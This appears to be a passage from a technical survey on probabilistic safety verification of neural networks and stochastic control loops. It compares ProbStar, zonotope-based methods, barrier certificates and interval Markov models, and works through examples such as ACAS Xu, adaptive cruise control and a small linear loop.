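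This calculation was easy because the loop is linear and its state is Gaussian. With a neural network in the loop, the density has to pass through the ReLUs.

### Star sets that carry a Gaussian

A star set consists of the points x = c + Vα whose coefficients α satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. The probabilistic star, or ProbStar, introduced in 2023, extends this by giving α a Gaussian distribution. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that α satisfies the inequalities.

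A network's weighted sums change only c and V, so the probability stays the same. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative splits the set in two. It leaves the piece where the input is at least zero unchanged, and sets that coordinate to zero in the piece where the input is at most zero. Each condition adds a linear inequality in α, so each piece is again a ProbStar. At the output, the unsafe set adds further inequalities. The pieces overlap only on their boundaries, so the probability of a violation is the sum of the probabilities of their unsafe parts.

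The number of pieces can double at every such ReLU. In the small loop, the state can have either sign after every step, and each sign activates a different ReLU. By step 20 the exact method has up to 2¹⁹ (524,288) pieces, although the loop behaves the same way on all of them.

*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes the main implementation, a 2025 tool. To save time, the tool can drop any piece whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, but the dropped probability has to count as possibly unsafe. In the small loop, a threshold of one in 100,000 would drop more than four-fifths of the pieces, since at most 100,000 pieces can have a probability that high.

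StarV doesn't rescale the density after truncation, so the total probability of the input set is P(G), not 1. It therefore reports the violation probability within this set as the minimum for the original Gaussian, and adds 1 − P(G) to get the maximum.

### The tail in the aircraft example

The standard test uses ACAS Xu, the family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the NNV comparison. Each network takes five inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds, and scores five manoeuvres. Under property P2, the first score must not be the highest when the inputs lie in a certain box.

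The ProbStar experiments assign each input an independent Gaussian, centred in its range, with a standard deviation of one-third of the half-width, so the box ends at three standard deviations. For property P2 on network 1-6, the reported probability mass inside the box is 0.986574, which equals 0.9973⁵, so all five inputs vary. The box excludes the other 1.34 per cent of the probability. For property P4 on network 1-9, the mass is 0.9973⁴, so only four inputs vary.

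In the 2023 results, the violation probability for P2 on network 1-6 was about 0.00002. Tran and colleagues later computed 0.0000091 for the same case by splitting the box into 376,352 pieces, of which 80,621 reached the unsafe set. For untruncated inputs, they give a maximum violation probability of 1.34 per cent. Almost all of this comes from the inputs that truncation excludes, whose total probability is about 1,480 times the computed violation probability. Even an analysis proving that no violation occurs inside the box would therefore barely lower the maximum.

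The size of the tail depends on the standard deviations, which were chosen in the experiments to fit the box. If the standard deviations were half as large, the same box would extend to six standard deviations and exclude only about one input in 100 million.

Dropping pieces with a probability below one in 100,000 cut the running time from 1,287 to 228 seconds. Because there were many such pieces, dropping them also raised the upper bound inside the box from 0.0009 to 5.4 per cent, and the maximum for untruncated inputs to 6.7 per cent.

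### Adaptive cruise control

StarV also handles closed loops, provided the plant is linear. Its main example is a car whose neural controller keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the safe distance as 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed. The goal is to find the probability that the cars come too close at some step up to T and then stay too close for five more steps.

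| Horizon T | Reported probability |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.37 to 3.41 in a billion |
| 20 | 1.902 to 1.907 per cent |
| 30 | 1.21 to 1.25 per cent |

These numbers can't all be right for one setup. A run that shows the pattern within 20 steps also shows it within 30, so the probability can't fall as T grows. Either the runs differed in a way Tran doesn't state, or at least one interval is wrong.

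The slides don't give the truncation level, but a related experiment suggests 2.5 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues checked another temporal property of a cruise controller and obtained a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 for horizons of 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. This equals 0.98758⁴, the probability that four independent Gaussian variables all fall within 2.5 standard deviations of their means. The property apparently holds for every starting state in the region, so 0.9512 is the probability of starting there. A second tool computed a positive safety margin at every horizon, which supports this reading.

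The constant value also suggests that only the starting state was random. If new noise were added to just one coordinate at each step and truncated at 2.5 standard deviations, only 54 per cent of the probability would remain after 50 steps.

If the experiment on the slides used the same cut, it excluded 4.9 per cent of starting states. That is more than twice the probability reported for T = 20 and about 14 million times the 3.4 in a billion reported for T = 10. With four variables, the cut would have to lie more than 6.1 standard deviations from the mean to exclude a smaller probability than the T = 10 figure. The T = 10 result is therefore best read as applying only to starting states inside the region.

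### When an "exact" probability changes

ProbStar's exact mode computes the reachable sets exactly but only estimates their probabilities. The probability of a general polytope under a multivariate Gaussian has no closed formula, and numerical routines usually approximate it by sampling.

The developers of a competing method used one laptop to rerun the ProbStar calculation for P2 on network 1-6, changing only the number of processor cores.

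| Run of the "exact" method | Violation probability |
| --- | --- |
| Published in 2023 | 18.7 in a million |
| Rerun with 8 cores | 15.6 in a million |
| Rerun with 4 cores | 6.8 in a million |
| Rerun with 1 core | 7.2 in a million |
| Published in 2025 | 9.1 in a million |

The violation probability of a fixed network can't depend on the computer. The difference in results between computers likely arises because splitting the work differently among cores changes the random samples.

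In simulation, Tran and colleagues found a still lower violation rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or four violations in ten million samples. A true rate of 9.1 in a million would have produced about 90. If both calculations used the same input distribution, the ProbStar figure is too high by at least a factor of about ten. The 80,621 unsafe pieces have an average mass of about 10⁻¹⁰, so an error of that size in each, all in the same direction, would account for most of the total.

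An overestimate of the violation probability is at least conservative, but the same table also contains an underestimate. The exact run on network 1-7 found all 500 output pieces unsafe, so property P3 fails everywhere in the input box. The violation probability inside the box therefore equals the box's probability mass, which a simple formula gives as 0.986574. When StarV dropped low-probability pieces, it reported an interval from 0.984972 to 0.985307. The correct value is above this interval, so the interval is unsound, although the sets used to compute it may be sound.

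A sound probability requires a sound set analysis and a bound on every numerical error, chosen so that the failure probability is never underestimated. An upper bound on failure can be computed by adding upper bounds on the unsafe masses or by subtracting lower bounds on the safe masses from one. Any mass not shown to be safe, including dropped pieces and the tail, must count as unsafe. In the P3 example, checking that the safe, unsafe and dropped masses add up to the known mass of the box would have revealed the error.

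For temporal properties, a pattern can occur several times in one run, so the corresponding pieces overlap. The sum of their masses is a safe upper bound. StarV's exact mode corrects for the overlaps by inclusion-exclusion, which alternately adds and subtracts the masses of intersections. A sound upper bound would then need an upper bound on every added mass and a lower bound on every subtracted mass.

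Simple shapes avoid most of these difficulties. The box formula needs only one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, and interval arithmetic can enclose each of them. A polytope lies inside every half-space that defines it, so the smallest of the half-space masses is an upper bound on the polytope's mass. These formulas still need careful programming in the tails, because in double-precision arithmetic Φ(k) rounds to exactly 1 from about k = 8.3, and 1 − Φ(k) is then computed as zero. Computing the tail directly with the complementary error function avoids the subtraction.

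Sampling can also support a guarantee at a stated confidence level. Here, four violations in ten million independent samples imply a violation rate of at most 0.92 in a million at 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies to the sampled distribution, so if that distribution was truncated, the probability of the removed tail must still be added to the bound.

### Slicing the distribution into boxes

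Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer analysis, the 2024 method whose developers reran ProbStar, cuts each input's distribution into intervals and weights each interval by its probability. Each combination of one interval per input forms a box, whose weight is the product of the interval weights if the inputs are independent. The method encloses each box in a zonotope and passes the zonotope through the network. The total weight of all boxes whose outputs are certainly unsafe is a lower bound on the violation probability, and the total weight of all boxes whose outputs might be unsafe is an upper bound.

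In the developers' toy example, two inputs are uniform on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Plain interval analysis can't rule out unsafe outputs. Halving each range gives four boxes, each with probability 0.25. Only one might reach the unsafe set, so the violation probability is between 0 and 0.25. The true probability is zero, because only inputs on the edge of the range reach the unsafe set. Dividing the ranges more finely lowers the upper bound towards zero.

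The input distribution itself may be uncertain. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation σ known only to lie between 0.10 and 0.12. The interval from 0.084 to 0.154 then covers the slice between the 80th and 90th percentiles for every allowed σ. Using this interval protects the result against the kind of error in σ that multiplied the small loop's truncation bound by 4.6, but it makes the boxes wider and the bounds looser.

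For P2 on network 1-6, a version that chooses the slices automatically took 112 seconds and put the violation probability between 0 and 2.76 per cent for inputs in the box. Counting the inputs outside the box raises the upper limit to about 4.1 per cent. That limit is far above ProbStar's "exact" value, but it is guaranteed. The 2.76 per cent limit is about half the one StarV obtains when it drops small pieces.

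Equal slices waste effort where the network is clearly safe, so *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A probabilistic hull is a box aligned with the Gaussian's axes, so its probability can be calculated with a formula. The algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided box with the largest probability and tests sample points in it. It tends to keep the points whose outputs lie close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree, a sequence of cuts that separates safe points from unsafe ones. The algorithm then uses bound propagation to try to prove that each new box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The samples only determine where to cut, so a poor sample slows the algorithm but doesn't invalidate the proof.

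The safe probability lies between the total mass of the safe boxes and one minus the total mass of the unsafe boxes. Because the masses come from the untruncated Gaussian, inputs outside the initial region count as undecided. Li and colleagues suggest an initial region with a mass above 99.999 per cent, but the aircraft results suggest they used a smaller one. In a second set of networks, trained to imitate the originals, the narrowest intervals are 0.0135 and 0.0136 wide, just above the mass outside a five-dimensional box at three standard deviations.

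On the original network 1-6, the method took 47 seconds to bound the safe probability between 0.984714 and 1. If the box ends at three standard deviations, the tail outside it accounts for 1.34 of the 1.53 percentage points between these bounds.

| Method, for P2 on network 1-6 | Upper bound inside the box | With excluded inputs | How it obtains the masses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProbStar, all pieces | 0.0009% | 1.34% | Numerical estimates |
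| ProbStar, small pieces dropped | 5.4% | 6.7% | Numerical estimates |
| Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer | 2.8% | 4.1% | Guaranteed intervals |
| Probabilistic hulls | 0.19% | 1.53% | Formula for boxes |

The comparison somewhat favours probabilistic hulls, because Li and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on this network and property. But with the same settings, they also obtained narrower intervals than ProbStar on the eight other networks they tested. Their method works on any network that bound propagation can handle, including networks with smooth activation functions, which ProbStar does not support.

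The problem quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. On nine-input networks that control a simulated rocket landing, the hull method left between 8 and 65 per cent of the probability undecided, while ProbStar left between 36 and 83 per cent.

### Probabilistic zonotopes

A linear system has no ReLUs to split a Gaussian, so the distribution can stay Gaussian at every step. *Safety Assessment for Stochastic Linear Systems using Enclosing Hulls* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2009) uses this for systems disturbed by both Gaussian noise and a bounded input whose distribution is unknown. Its probabilistic zonotope is a Gaussian whose mean may lie anywhere in a zonotope. At each step, the zonotope of possible means and the covariance matrix pass through the system separately.

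The method bounds the probability of an unsafe set by taking the largest density that any allowed mean could produce at each point. The resulting function, called the enclosing hull, lies above every possible density, so its integral over the unsafe set is an upper bound on that probability.

If an unknown force of at most 0.01 also acts on the small loop at every step, it can shift the mean by up to 0.02 in either direction. In the long run, this raises the hull bound on the probability of being unsafe at a given step from 2.0 to 5.1 in ten million. The analysis can therefore use the worst case for the small force and still treat the noise probabilistically.

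Althoff and colleagues do truncate for part of the calculation. They enclose the hull in a stack of polytopes of constant height and ignore the density beyond γ standard deviations. They then add the ignored mass to the result:

bound = 1 − erf(γ/√2)²ⁿ + (total volume under the stack over the unsafe set).

Here erf(γ/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian variable stays within γ standard deviations of its mean. The exponent is 2n rather than n because the method truncates the contributions of the initial state and the disturbances separately. With γ = 3 in five dimensions, the added term is 2.7 per cent. Each bound applies to a single time interval, not to the whole run. The matrix operations are fast enough that 500 intervals of a 100-dimensional system took 29 seconds in 2009.

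The hull isn't a probability density, and its total mass can exceed one. This becomes a problem when the set of means is large compared with the spread of the Gaussian. In a test by Kousik that treated a uniformly distributed starting state as a set of possible means, the bound exceeded one at 39 of 251 steps. With a tighter hull, the bound stayed below 0.89, while the highest simulated probability was 0.38.

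*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the representation to linear systems whose equations have to be learned from data. It distinguishes disturbances during data recording, which are now fixed and limit the possible models, from future disturbances, but it truncates both, using the same formula for the box size as in Gaussian whitening. The data enter as one long vector, so more recorded steps require a larger box, just as a longer horizon does.

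### Zonotents and the chance of ever leaving

A zonotent, which Kousik introduced in November 2026, is a zonotope with a probability density on it, usually a truncated Gaussian. Unlike a probabilistic zonotope, it assigns no probability outside the set. The density also helps with simplifying zonotopes, which tools do regularly because every step adds generator vectors. The simpler zonotope usually encloses the original, and the excess volume accumulates. In a ten-dimensional test over 20 steps, the best enclosures reached about a trillion times the volume of the ellipsoid that contained 99.9 per cent of the probability.

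Kousik's alternative discards parts of the set that carry little probability, up to a chosen limit. The "free" version replaces the set with a whitened box that has the required probability mass, which may leave out some reachable states and include some unreachable ones. It took at most two milliseconds per reduction and stayed within the limit in every dimension tested. Versions that stay inside the original set kept more of its structure but were too slow in six or more dimensions.

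After many reductions, the true state could be in any of the discarded parts. Kousik bounds the probability that it ever leaves the sequence of reduced sets K(0), K(1), …, K(N). Let q(t) be the density of x(t), counting only runs that stayed in every earlier set. The mass of q(t) outside K(t) is the probability that a run first leaves at step t. Each run has at most one first exit, so the sum of these masses over all steps is exactly the probability of ever leaving.

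The function q(t) is hard to compute, because it stops being Gaussian as soon as K(0) cuts it. The proof therefore uses a larger function p̄(t), which starts above the true density. At each step, the method restricts p̄(t) to K(t), applies the linear map and combines the result with a function that lies above the noise density. None of these operations can push p̄ below q. Hence

P(x(t) ∉ K(t) for some t ≤ N) ≤ Σ ∫ p̄(t) dx,

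where the integral at step t covers the region outside K(t), and the sum runs from 0 to N. If every reduction discards at most a mass ζ of p̄(t), the whole run adds at most the number of reductions times ζ.

The sets K(t) may also be the safe sets, and the sum then bounds the failure probability. This bound can be tighter than a union bound over the states, which counts a run again at every step it spends outside the safe set. In the small loop the improvement would be negligible, because a state that has just passed 0.6 falls back to about 0.3 and is still unsafe at the next step only about once in 500 times. The bound helps more in systems that stay in the unsafe region longer.

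For truncated Gaussian noise, p̄ can be a Gaussian multiplied by α, the reciprocal of the probability that all the draws so far would have stayed within their limits. The discarded masses are easy to compute in two dimensions, where a closed formula covers polygons. In n dimensions, for n above two, a zonotope with m generators splits into as many as "m choose n" slanted boxes, each of which needs its own numerical integral. Kousik therefore uses half-space formulas to get guaranteed lower bounds on the retained mass.

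In one experiment, a robot 0.4 metres wide had to pass through a gap, with truncated Gaussian tracking errors. The full reachable sets certified a gap of 0.97 metres. The reduced sets certified gaps of 0.56 to 0.60 metres, with a probability of at most 1.2 per cent of ever leaving the sets. In a million simulated runs, slightly under 0.8 per cent left them. Simple confidence ellipses certified a gap of 0.55 metres for the same allowed probability of error, so the density didn't narrow the gap here, but it did provide sets that further zonotope calculations could use.

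The 1.2 per cent bound applies to truncated noise. The factor α was 1.007 after 12 steps, so ordinary Gaussian draws would all stay within the truncation limits in 99.3 per cent of runs. Including the other 0.7 per cent of runs would raise the bound to about 1.9 per cent.

In another experiment, a robot slid an open cup of water 40 centimetres without knowing exactly how full it was. Worst-case analysis accepted no slide of two seconds or less. The zonotent bound accepted one that took 1.05 seconds, with a spill probability of at most 0.88 per cent. The probability estimated from simulations was 0.37 per cent. A union bound over the steps would have been 2.4 times as large as the zonotent bound. The truncation mattered because the effect of the unknown fill depth grows with the motion of the water, and that motion has a maximum only if the noise is bounded.

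Untruncated Gaussian noise would change this result much more than it changes the result of the gap experiment. The slide and the rest period after it take 155 steps, and the analysis truncates 157 random quantities at three standard deviations. Without truncation, at least one of these quantities would fall outside its limits in 35 per cent of runs, and the spill bound would rise from under 1 per cent to about 35 per cent.

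### Tests on neural control loops

Only ProbStar has been through tests with a neural controller in a closed loop.

| Method | Systems in the published tests | Random quantities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProbStar and StarV | Networks, linear systems, and neural loops with linear plants | Network inputs; apparently only the starting state in the cruise-control loop |
| Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer | Networks only | Network inputs |
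| Probabilistic hulls | Networks only | Network inputs |
| Probabilistic zonotopes | Linear systems only | Starting state and continuing noise |
| Zonotents | Linear systems only | Starting state and noise at every step |

None of these tests combines a neural controller with fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The obstacle is the number of random variables. A network with five inputs has five random variables regardless of its depth, but a loop with n noise coordinates per step has nT after T steps. A method that slices every random variable would produce about 95 trillion boxes if it cut each of the small loop's 20 noise values into only five intervals.

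## Certificates and finite models that average over all the noise

Two families of methods study a single step from every possible state, which avoids dividing up the noise of a whole run. A certificate gives each state a risk score whose average rises only slowly from one step to the next. A finite Markov model divides the state space into cells and bounds the probability of moving from one cell to another. Both average over the whole Gaussian, so in principle neither needs bounded noise. However, software that computes these averages for a neural network often reintroduces a cutoff.

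### The certificate inequality

Let V be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 on every unsafe state. Suppose that one step from any safe state x raises its expected value by at most c:

E[V(f(x, π(x)) + w)] ≤ V(x) + c.

Then the failure probability satisfies

P(F) ≤ V(x(0)) + cT.

To prove this, we freeze the value of V in each run at the first unsafe state. The expected value rises by at most c per step before that moment and stays constant afterwards, so the average frozen value after T steps is at most V(x(0)) + cT. The frozen value is at least 1 in every run that has failed, so by Markov's inequality the probability of failure is also at most V(x(0)) + cT. A run that returns to safety still counts as failed, so the bound covers the whole trajectory.

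Control theorists call V a stochastic barrier function or barrier certificate. If c is zero, the frozen values form a supermartingale, and V is a supermartingale certificate. The conditions on V are static, so an analyst can check them without following the system through time, as *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) points out.

For the small loop, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), take

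V(x) = exp(30(x² − 0.36)),

which equals 1 at the safety limits ±0.6 and 0.0000204 at the starting state. A Gaussian variable y with mean m and variance s² satisfies

E[exp(ay²)] = exp(am²/(1 − 2as²)) / √(1 − 2as²), provided that 2as² < 1.

Here a = 30, m = 0.5x and s² = 0.01, so 1 − 2as² = 0.4 and the expected value after one step is 1.581 exp(18.75x² − 10.8). The rise is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.581 × 0.0000204. Hence c = 0.0000119 and

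P(F) ≤ 0.0000204 + 20 × 0.0000119 = 0.00026, or 0.026 per cent.

This bound is about 210 times smaller than the truncation bound of 5.4 per cent and close to the 0.023 per cent from the deviation bound. Replacing the coefficient 30 in V with 33.5 makes V rise faster towards the limits and lowers the bound to 0.012 per cent.

No choice of V gives a useful bound with c = 0 here. Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of any bounded safe set, as Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) note in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, so the probability of ever failing is 1. With c = 0, the starting value V(x(0)) is an upper bound on that probability, so it must be at least 1.

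The certificate is more fragile than truncation because it uses more information about the noise. It requires the expected rise to be at most c given everything that happened before, so, like the deviation bound, it doesn't cover a gust that lasts for the whole run. With such a gust, the failure probability is ten times the certificate's bound. The certificate is also more sensitive to errors in σ. At σ = 0.12 the certificate above is no longer valid, and a similar one with a coefficient of 20.9 gives a bound of 0.68 per cent. A 20 per cent increase in σ therefore multiplies the bound by 26, compared with 4.6 for truncation.

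*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes how to catch such errors during operation. A monitor observes how V changes, subtracts an upper bound on the permitted drift, and places a notional bet that the remainder is positive. If the certificate's condition holds, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 per cent, so such a gain is strong evidence that the condition does not hold for the machine.

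### The outer noise cell

E[exp(ay²)] has a formula because the small loop is linear and V has a convenient form. When V is itself a neural network, there is usually no such formula, and averaging over samples gives an estimate instead of a bound. Software therefore divides the possible noise values into cells, uses bound propagation to bound V from above on each cell, and adds up these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. Finitely many bounded cells can't cover a Gaussian's whole range, so an outer cell must cover everything beyond kσ.

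The result depends on how the software bounds V inside each cell. For the exponential certificate at x = 0, the exact expected value after one step is 0.0000323. With cells one standard deviation wide, out to k = 5, using the largest value of V in each cell gives 0.0000596, which is 85 per cent too high. A linear bound αw + γ on each cell gives 0.0000374, which is 16 per cent too high. With the linear bound, each cell contributes α times the partial expectation of the noise (the integral of w times its density over the cell) plus γ times the cell's probability. The partial expectation and the probability both have closed forms for a Gaussian with independent coordinates, and Mathiesen and colleagues use them for neural certificates.

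These figures come from capping V at 1 in the outer cell. Capping is always allowed because min(V, 1) satisfies the same conditions as V with the same c. The outer cell then adds at most its tail mass to c, and at most T times that mass over T steps, which is the union bound from plain truncation.

At k = 3 this term alone is 5.4 per cent, which would hide the certificate's advantage. At k = 5 it is 0.0011 per cent. Plain truncation fails at k = 5, but the certificate still works because it weights large noise values by their probability, and the larger k only requires more cells.

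If V is unbounded, the tail mass alone is not enough to bound the error from truncating the noise. For example, if the coefficient in the exponential certificate is 50 or more, V grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density shrinks, so its expected value is infinite from every state. Any truncation of the noise gives a finite average, but adding the tail mass to that average does not give a valid bound on the expected value.

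For a V that grows at most linearly, one more term is sufficient. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of V, and let F(x) be the next state without noise. Then V(F(x) + w) ≤ V(F(x)) + K|w|, and for one-dimensional noise the outer cell contributes at most

2(1 − Φ(k)) × V(F(x)) + K × E[|w|; |w| > kσ].

The last factor is the average of |w| when draws inside the cutoff count as zero. Write φ for the standard normal density. Since the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z),

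E[|w|; |w| > kσ] = 2σ ∫ zφ(z) dz = 2σφ(k),

where the integral runs from k to infinity.

A network with two ReLUs makes this concrete:

V(x) = 10 max(0, x − 0.5) + 10 max(0, −x − 0.5).

V is zero up to |x| = 0.5 and reaches 1 at the safety limit, so K = 10. With exact expectations, c is 0.0020 and the failure bound is 4.0 per cent. From a safe state of the small loop, |F(x)| is at most 0.3. V is zero there, so only the second part of the outer cell's contribution remains. At k = 3 this part is 10 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.00443 = 0.0089 per step, or 18 per cent over the horizon, which is more than three times the contribution with a cap. At k = 5 it falls to 0.006 per cent over the horizon.

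### Mapping the noise to a bounded interval

The probability integral transform seems to avoid the outer cell. If u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then σΦ⁻¹(u) is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Software can therefore treat u as the random input and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into finitely many cells, each with probability equal to its width.

The two end cells still contain the tails of the noise. With 1,000 equal cells, each end cell contains all the noise beyond 3.09 standard deviations on its side. If V is capped at 1, the end cells add 0.002 to c, or 4 per cent over 20 steps. Moving the cutoff to five standard deviations would take about 3.5 million equal cells, so it is better to make the end cells narrower than the rest. If V is unbounded, its largest value in an end cell may be infinite, as it was before the transform.

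Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use this transform for unbounded noise. Their certificate V must fall by at least ε per step, on average, outside a target region. This proves that the state reaches the region with probability one, in an expected time of at most V(x(0))/ε. A learner trains V as a neural network, and a verifier checks the condition and returns states where it fails.

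The theorem nevertheless excludes ordinary additive Gaussian noise, because it assumes that the state always stays in a closed and bounded set, where any continuous V has a finite maximum, and that no disturbance can push the state out of the target region. Both experiments used triangular noise, which has a maximum size. The controllers were networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. The method certified a two-dimensional system after four rounds of learning and checking and an inverted pendulum after two.

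In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) write every random input as a transformed uniform variable, which covers Gaussian, discrete and state-dependent distributions. The neural certificate is at least 1 on a target set and never rises on average outside it, so its value at the starting state bounds the probability of reaching the target. A solver for logical formulas checks that these conditions hold for all states and returns a counterexample if they don't. When the training used the program's equations as well as samples, the bounds were smaller than or comparable to those of an earlier symbolic method on all of that method's benchmarks. Because the certificate has c = 0, it gives only the trivial bound for machines like the small loop.

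### What a certificate assumes outside the grid

Mathiesen and colleagues use a finite horizon and additive noise, which can be Gaussian. They restrict the analysis to a bounded region X, stop each run when it leaves X, and set the certificate to zero outside X. Noise larger than the width of X always takes the state out of X, where the certificate adds nothing to the expected value, so finitely many bounded noise cells are enough.

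This convention removes the tail from the calculation without accounting for its probability. The paper defines safety as staying in a safe set inside X, so a jump straight out of X is a failure. But with a value of zero outside X, the certificate counts only runs that land in the unsafe part of X. The omission is harmless if X extends far beyond the safe set. With X = [−1, 1] in the small loop, a jump from a safe state to beyond 1 requires a draw of at least seven standard deviations. But if X ended at the safety limits ±0.6, the function V = 0 would meet every condition and wrongly certify a failure probability of zero. Setting V to 1 outside X would correct this.

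The experiments compared neural certificates with polynomial ones found by sum-of-squares optimisation, the standard method at the time. All the neural certificates had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On a two-dimensional polynomial system, the neural certificate gave a lower bound of 99.2 per cent on the probability of safety, compared with 68.1 per cent for the best polynomial. On a three-dimensional car model, the neural bound was 87.0 per cent, while the polynomial method either ran out of memory or returned zero. On a linear system, both bounds exceeded 99.97 per cent, but the polynomial method took minutes and the neural one took a few hours. The neural bounds depend on the convention outside X, so they don't cover runs that jump over the unsafe part of X.

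Piecewise constant certificates avoid both the noise cells and the problem at the edge. They divide the safe set into cells, give V a constant value on each, and set V to 1 everywhere else. The expected value of V after a step is then a sum of the probabilities of landing in each region, each multiplied by V's value there. For Gaussian noise, these probabilities have a closed form in terms of the error function, and the term for landing outside the safe set includes the entire tail.

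In the small loop, the crudest version sets V to 0 on all safe states and 1 on all unsafe ones. Then c is the largest probability of failing in one step from a safe state. The worst safe state is 0.6. From there the loop moves to 0.3 plus noise, and it fails if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in one direction. This gives c = 0.00135 and a failure bound of 2.7 per cent, already half the truncation bound.

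Adding one level to V improves the bound considerably. Let V be 0 for |x| up to 0.4, 0.00153 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 1 beyond 0.6. The largest expected rise in V is 0.000066 from the inner band and slightly less from the outer band. V starts at zero, so the failure bound is 20 × 0.000066, or 0.13 per cent.

*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) presents ways to find such certificates by linear programming and other optimisation methods. It reports better results than sum-of-squares and neural certificates on systems with up to eight dimensions. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) extends the method to choose a controller along with the certificate, with one fixed command per cell.

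| System in the 2025 tests | Cells | Proven safety over 50 steps | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, two states | 100 | 98% | 2.4 seconds |
| Room temperatures, three states | 900 | 95% | 8 minutes |
| Unicycle, four states | 2,400 | 95% | 66 minutes |

The noise in these tests was an untruncated Gaussian. The team also tested the linear system with an obstacle inside the safe set. The certificate allowed a failure probability of up to 4 per cent, and 6 of 500 simulated runs failed. Computing time rises steeply because the linear program has about 3K² variables for K cells, or 17 million for the unicycle. The paper notes that setting c to zero extends the method to infinite horizons. For Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, this extension can give only the trivial bound.

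### Certificates in continuous time

In continuous time the tail disappears from the certificate's condition altogether. A stochastic differential equation

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW

describes a state that drifts at rate f while Brownian motion W disturbs it. Over any period, the change in W is Gaussian and unbounded. Over a very short period it is almost always tiny, and the expected change in V depends only on the first two derivatives of V. In one dimension, the expected rate of change is

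f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x),

known as the generator of the process applied to V. To check that this rate is negative, software needs cells for the state but none for the noise.

Continuity also solves the problem at the edge, because a path can't leave the safe set without crossing the unsafe layer around it, where the certificate is large.

In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) were the first to train and formally verify neural certificates for such equations. Their two examples were an inverted pendulum with a neural controller and a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state. Each verification took 15 to 21 seconds on average, and training required about three verifications for the pendulum and eleven for the Brownian motion.

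The certificates were meant to prove that the state reaches a target without entering the unsafe set, and then stays there forever with at least a stated probability. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the centre of the target, which is true of geometric Brownian motion. But the pendulum's noise has constant strength and will eventually push the state out of any bounded target, so only the claim about reaching the target safely is meaningful for the pendulum.

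Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, dropped the requirement to stay. They used bound propagation during training, with a loss that is zero only if the certificate's conditions hold on every cell. On geometric Brownian motion with a required success probability of 95 per cent, the earlier method ran out of memory in three dimensions. The new one took 11 minutes in three dimensions, 71 minutes in four and 32 hours in five, as the number of cells rose from about 7,300 to 342,000. Training a neural controller and a certificate together for a three-dimensional model of the XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft took 23 hours.

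For ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples of the state. A million samples showed, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the certificate's conditions fail on at most 0.013 per cent of the sampling distribution. The computation took about a minute and a half. It does not establish the bound on failure, because that bound requires the conditions to hold everywhere, and the samples can't rule out a violation in the remaining 0.013 per cent.

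A continuous-time certificate does not automatically apply to a controller that acts in steps. Neustroev and colleagues illustrate the difference with dynamics like those of the small loop. A deviation shrinks to 50 per cent of its size in one step of the discrete version, but to only 61 per cent in one unit of time under the equation dX = −0.5X dt + dW.

### Interval Markov models

A Markov chain moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. To build one from a control loop, software divides the safe set into cells and treats each cell as a state. The probability of reaching another cell depends on where the machine is within its current cell, so the software computes a lower and an upper bound on each probability. The result is an interval Markov chain, or an interval Markov decision process if a controller can choose between actions.

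One additional absorbing state represents everything outside the grid, and a run that enters it never leaves. The probability of moving to it from each cell includes all the noise that could carry the machine off the grid, however large, so the Gaussian does not need to be truncated.

For the small loop, the two bands from the staircase certificate give a model with three states.

| From | To inner band, \|x\| ≤ 0.4 | To outer band, 0.4 < \|x\| ≤ 0.6 | To failure |
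| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner band | 97.7% to 99.99% | 0.006% to 2.27% | 0.0000002% to 0.0032% |
| Outer band | 84.1% to 97.7% | 2.27% to 15.7% | 0.0032% to 0.135% |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The worst case is always the state in the band that lies furthest from zero. Let a(t) and b(t) be upper bounds on the probability of failing within t steps from the inner and outer band, with a(0) = b(0) = 0. Then

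a(t+1) = 0.0000317 + 0.0227 b(t) + 0.9772 a(t),

b(t+1) = 0.00135 + 0.1573 b(t) + 0.8413 a(t).

After 20 steps a is 0.0013, so the failure bound is 0.13 per cent, almost the same as with the staircase certificate. Six bands of width 0.1 lower the bound to 0.003 per cent, about eight times the sum of the exact single-step probabilities.

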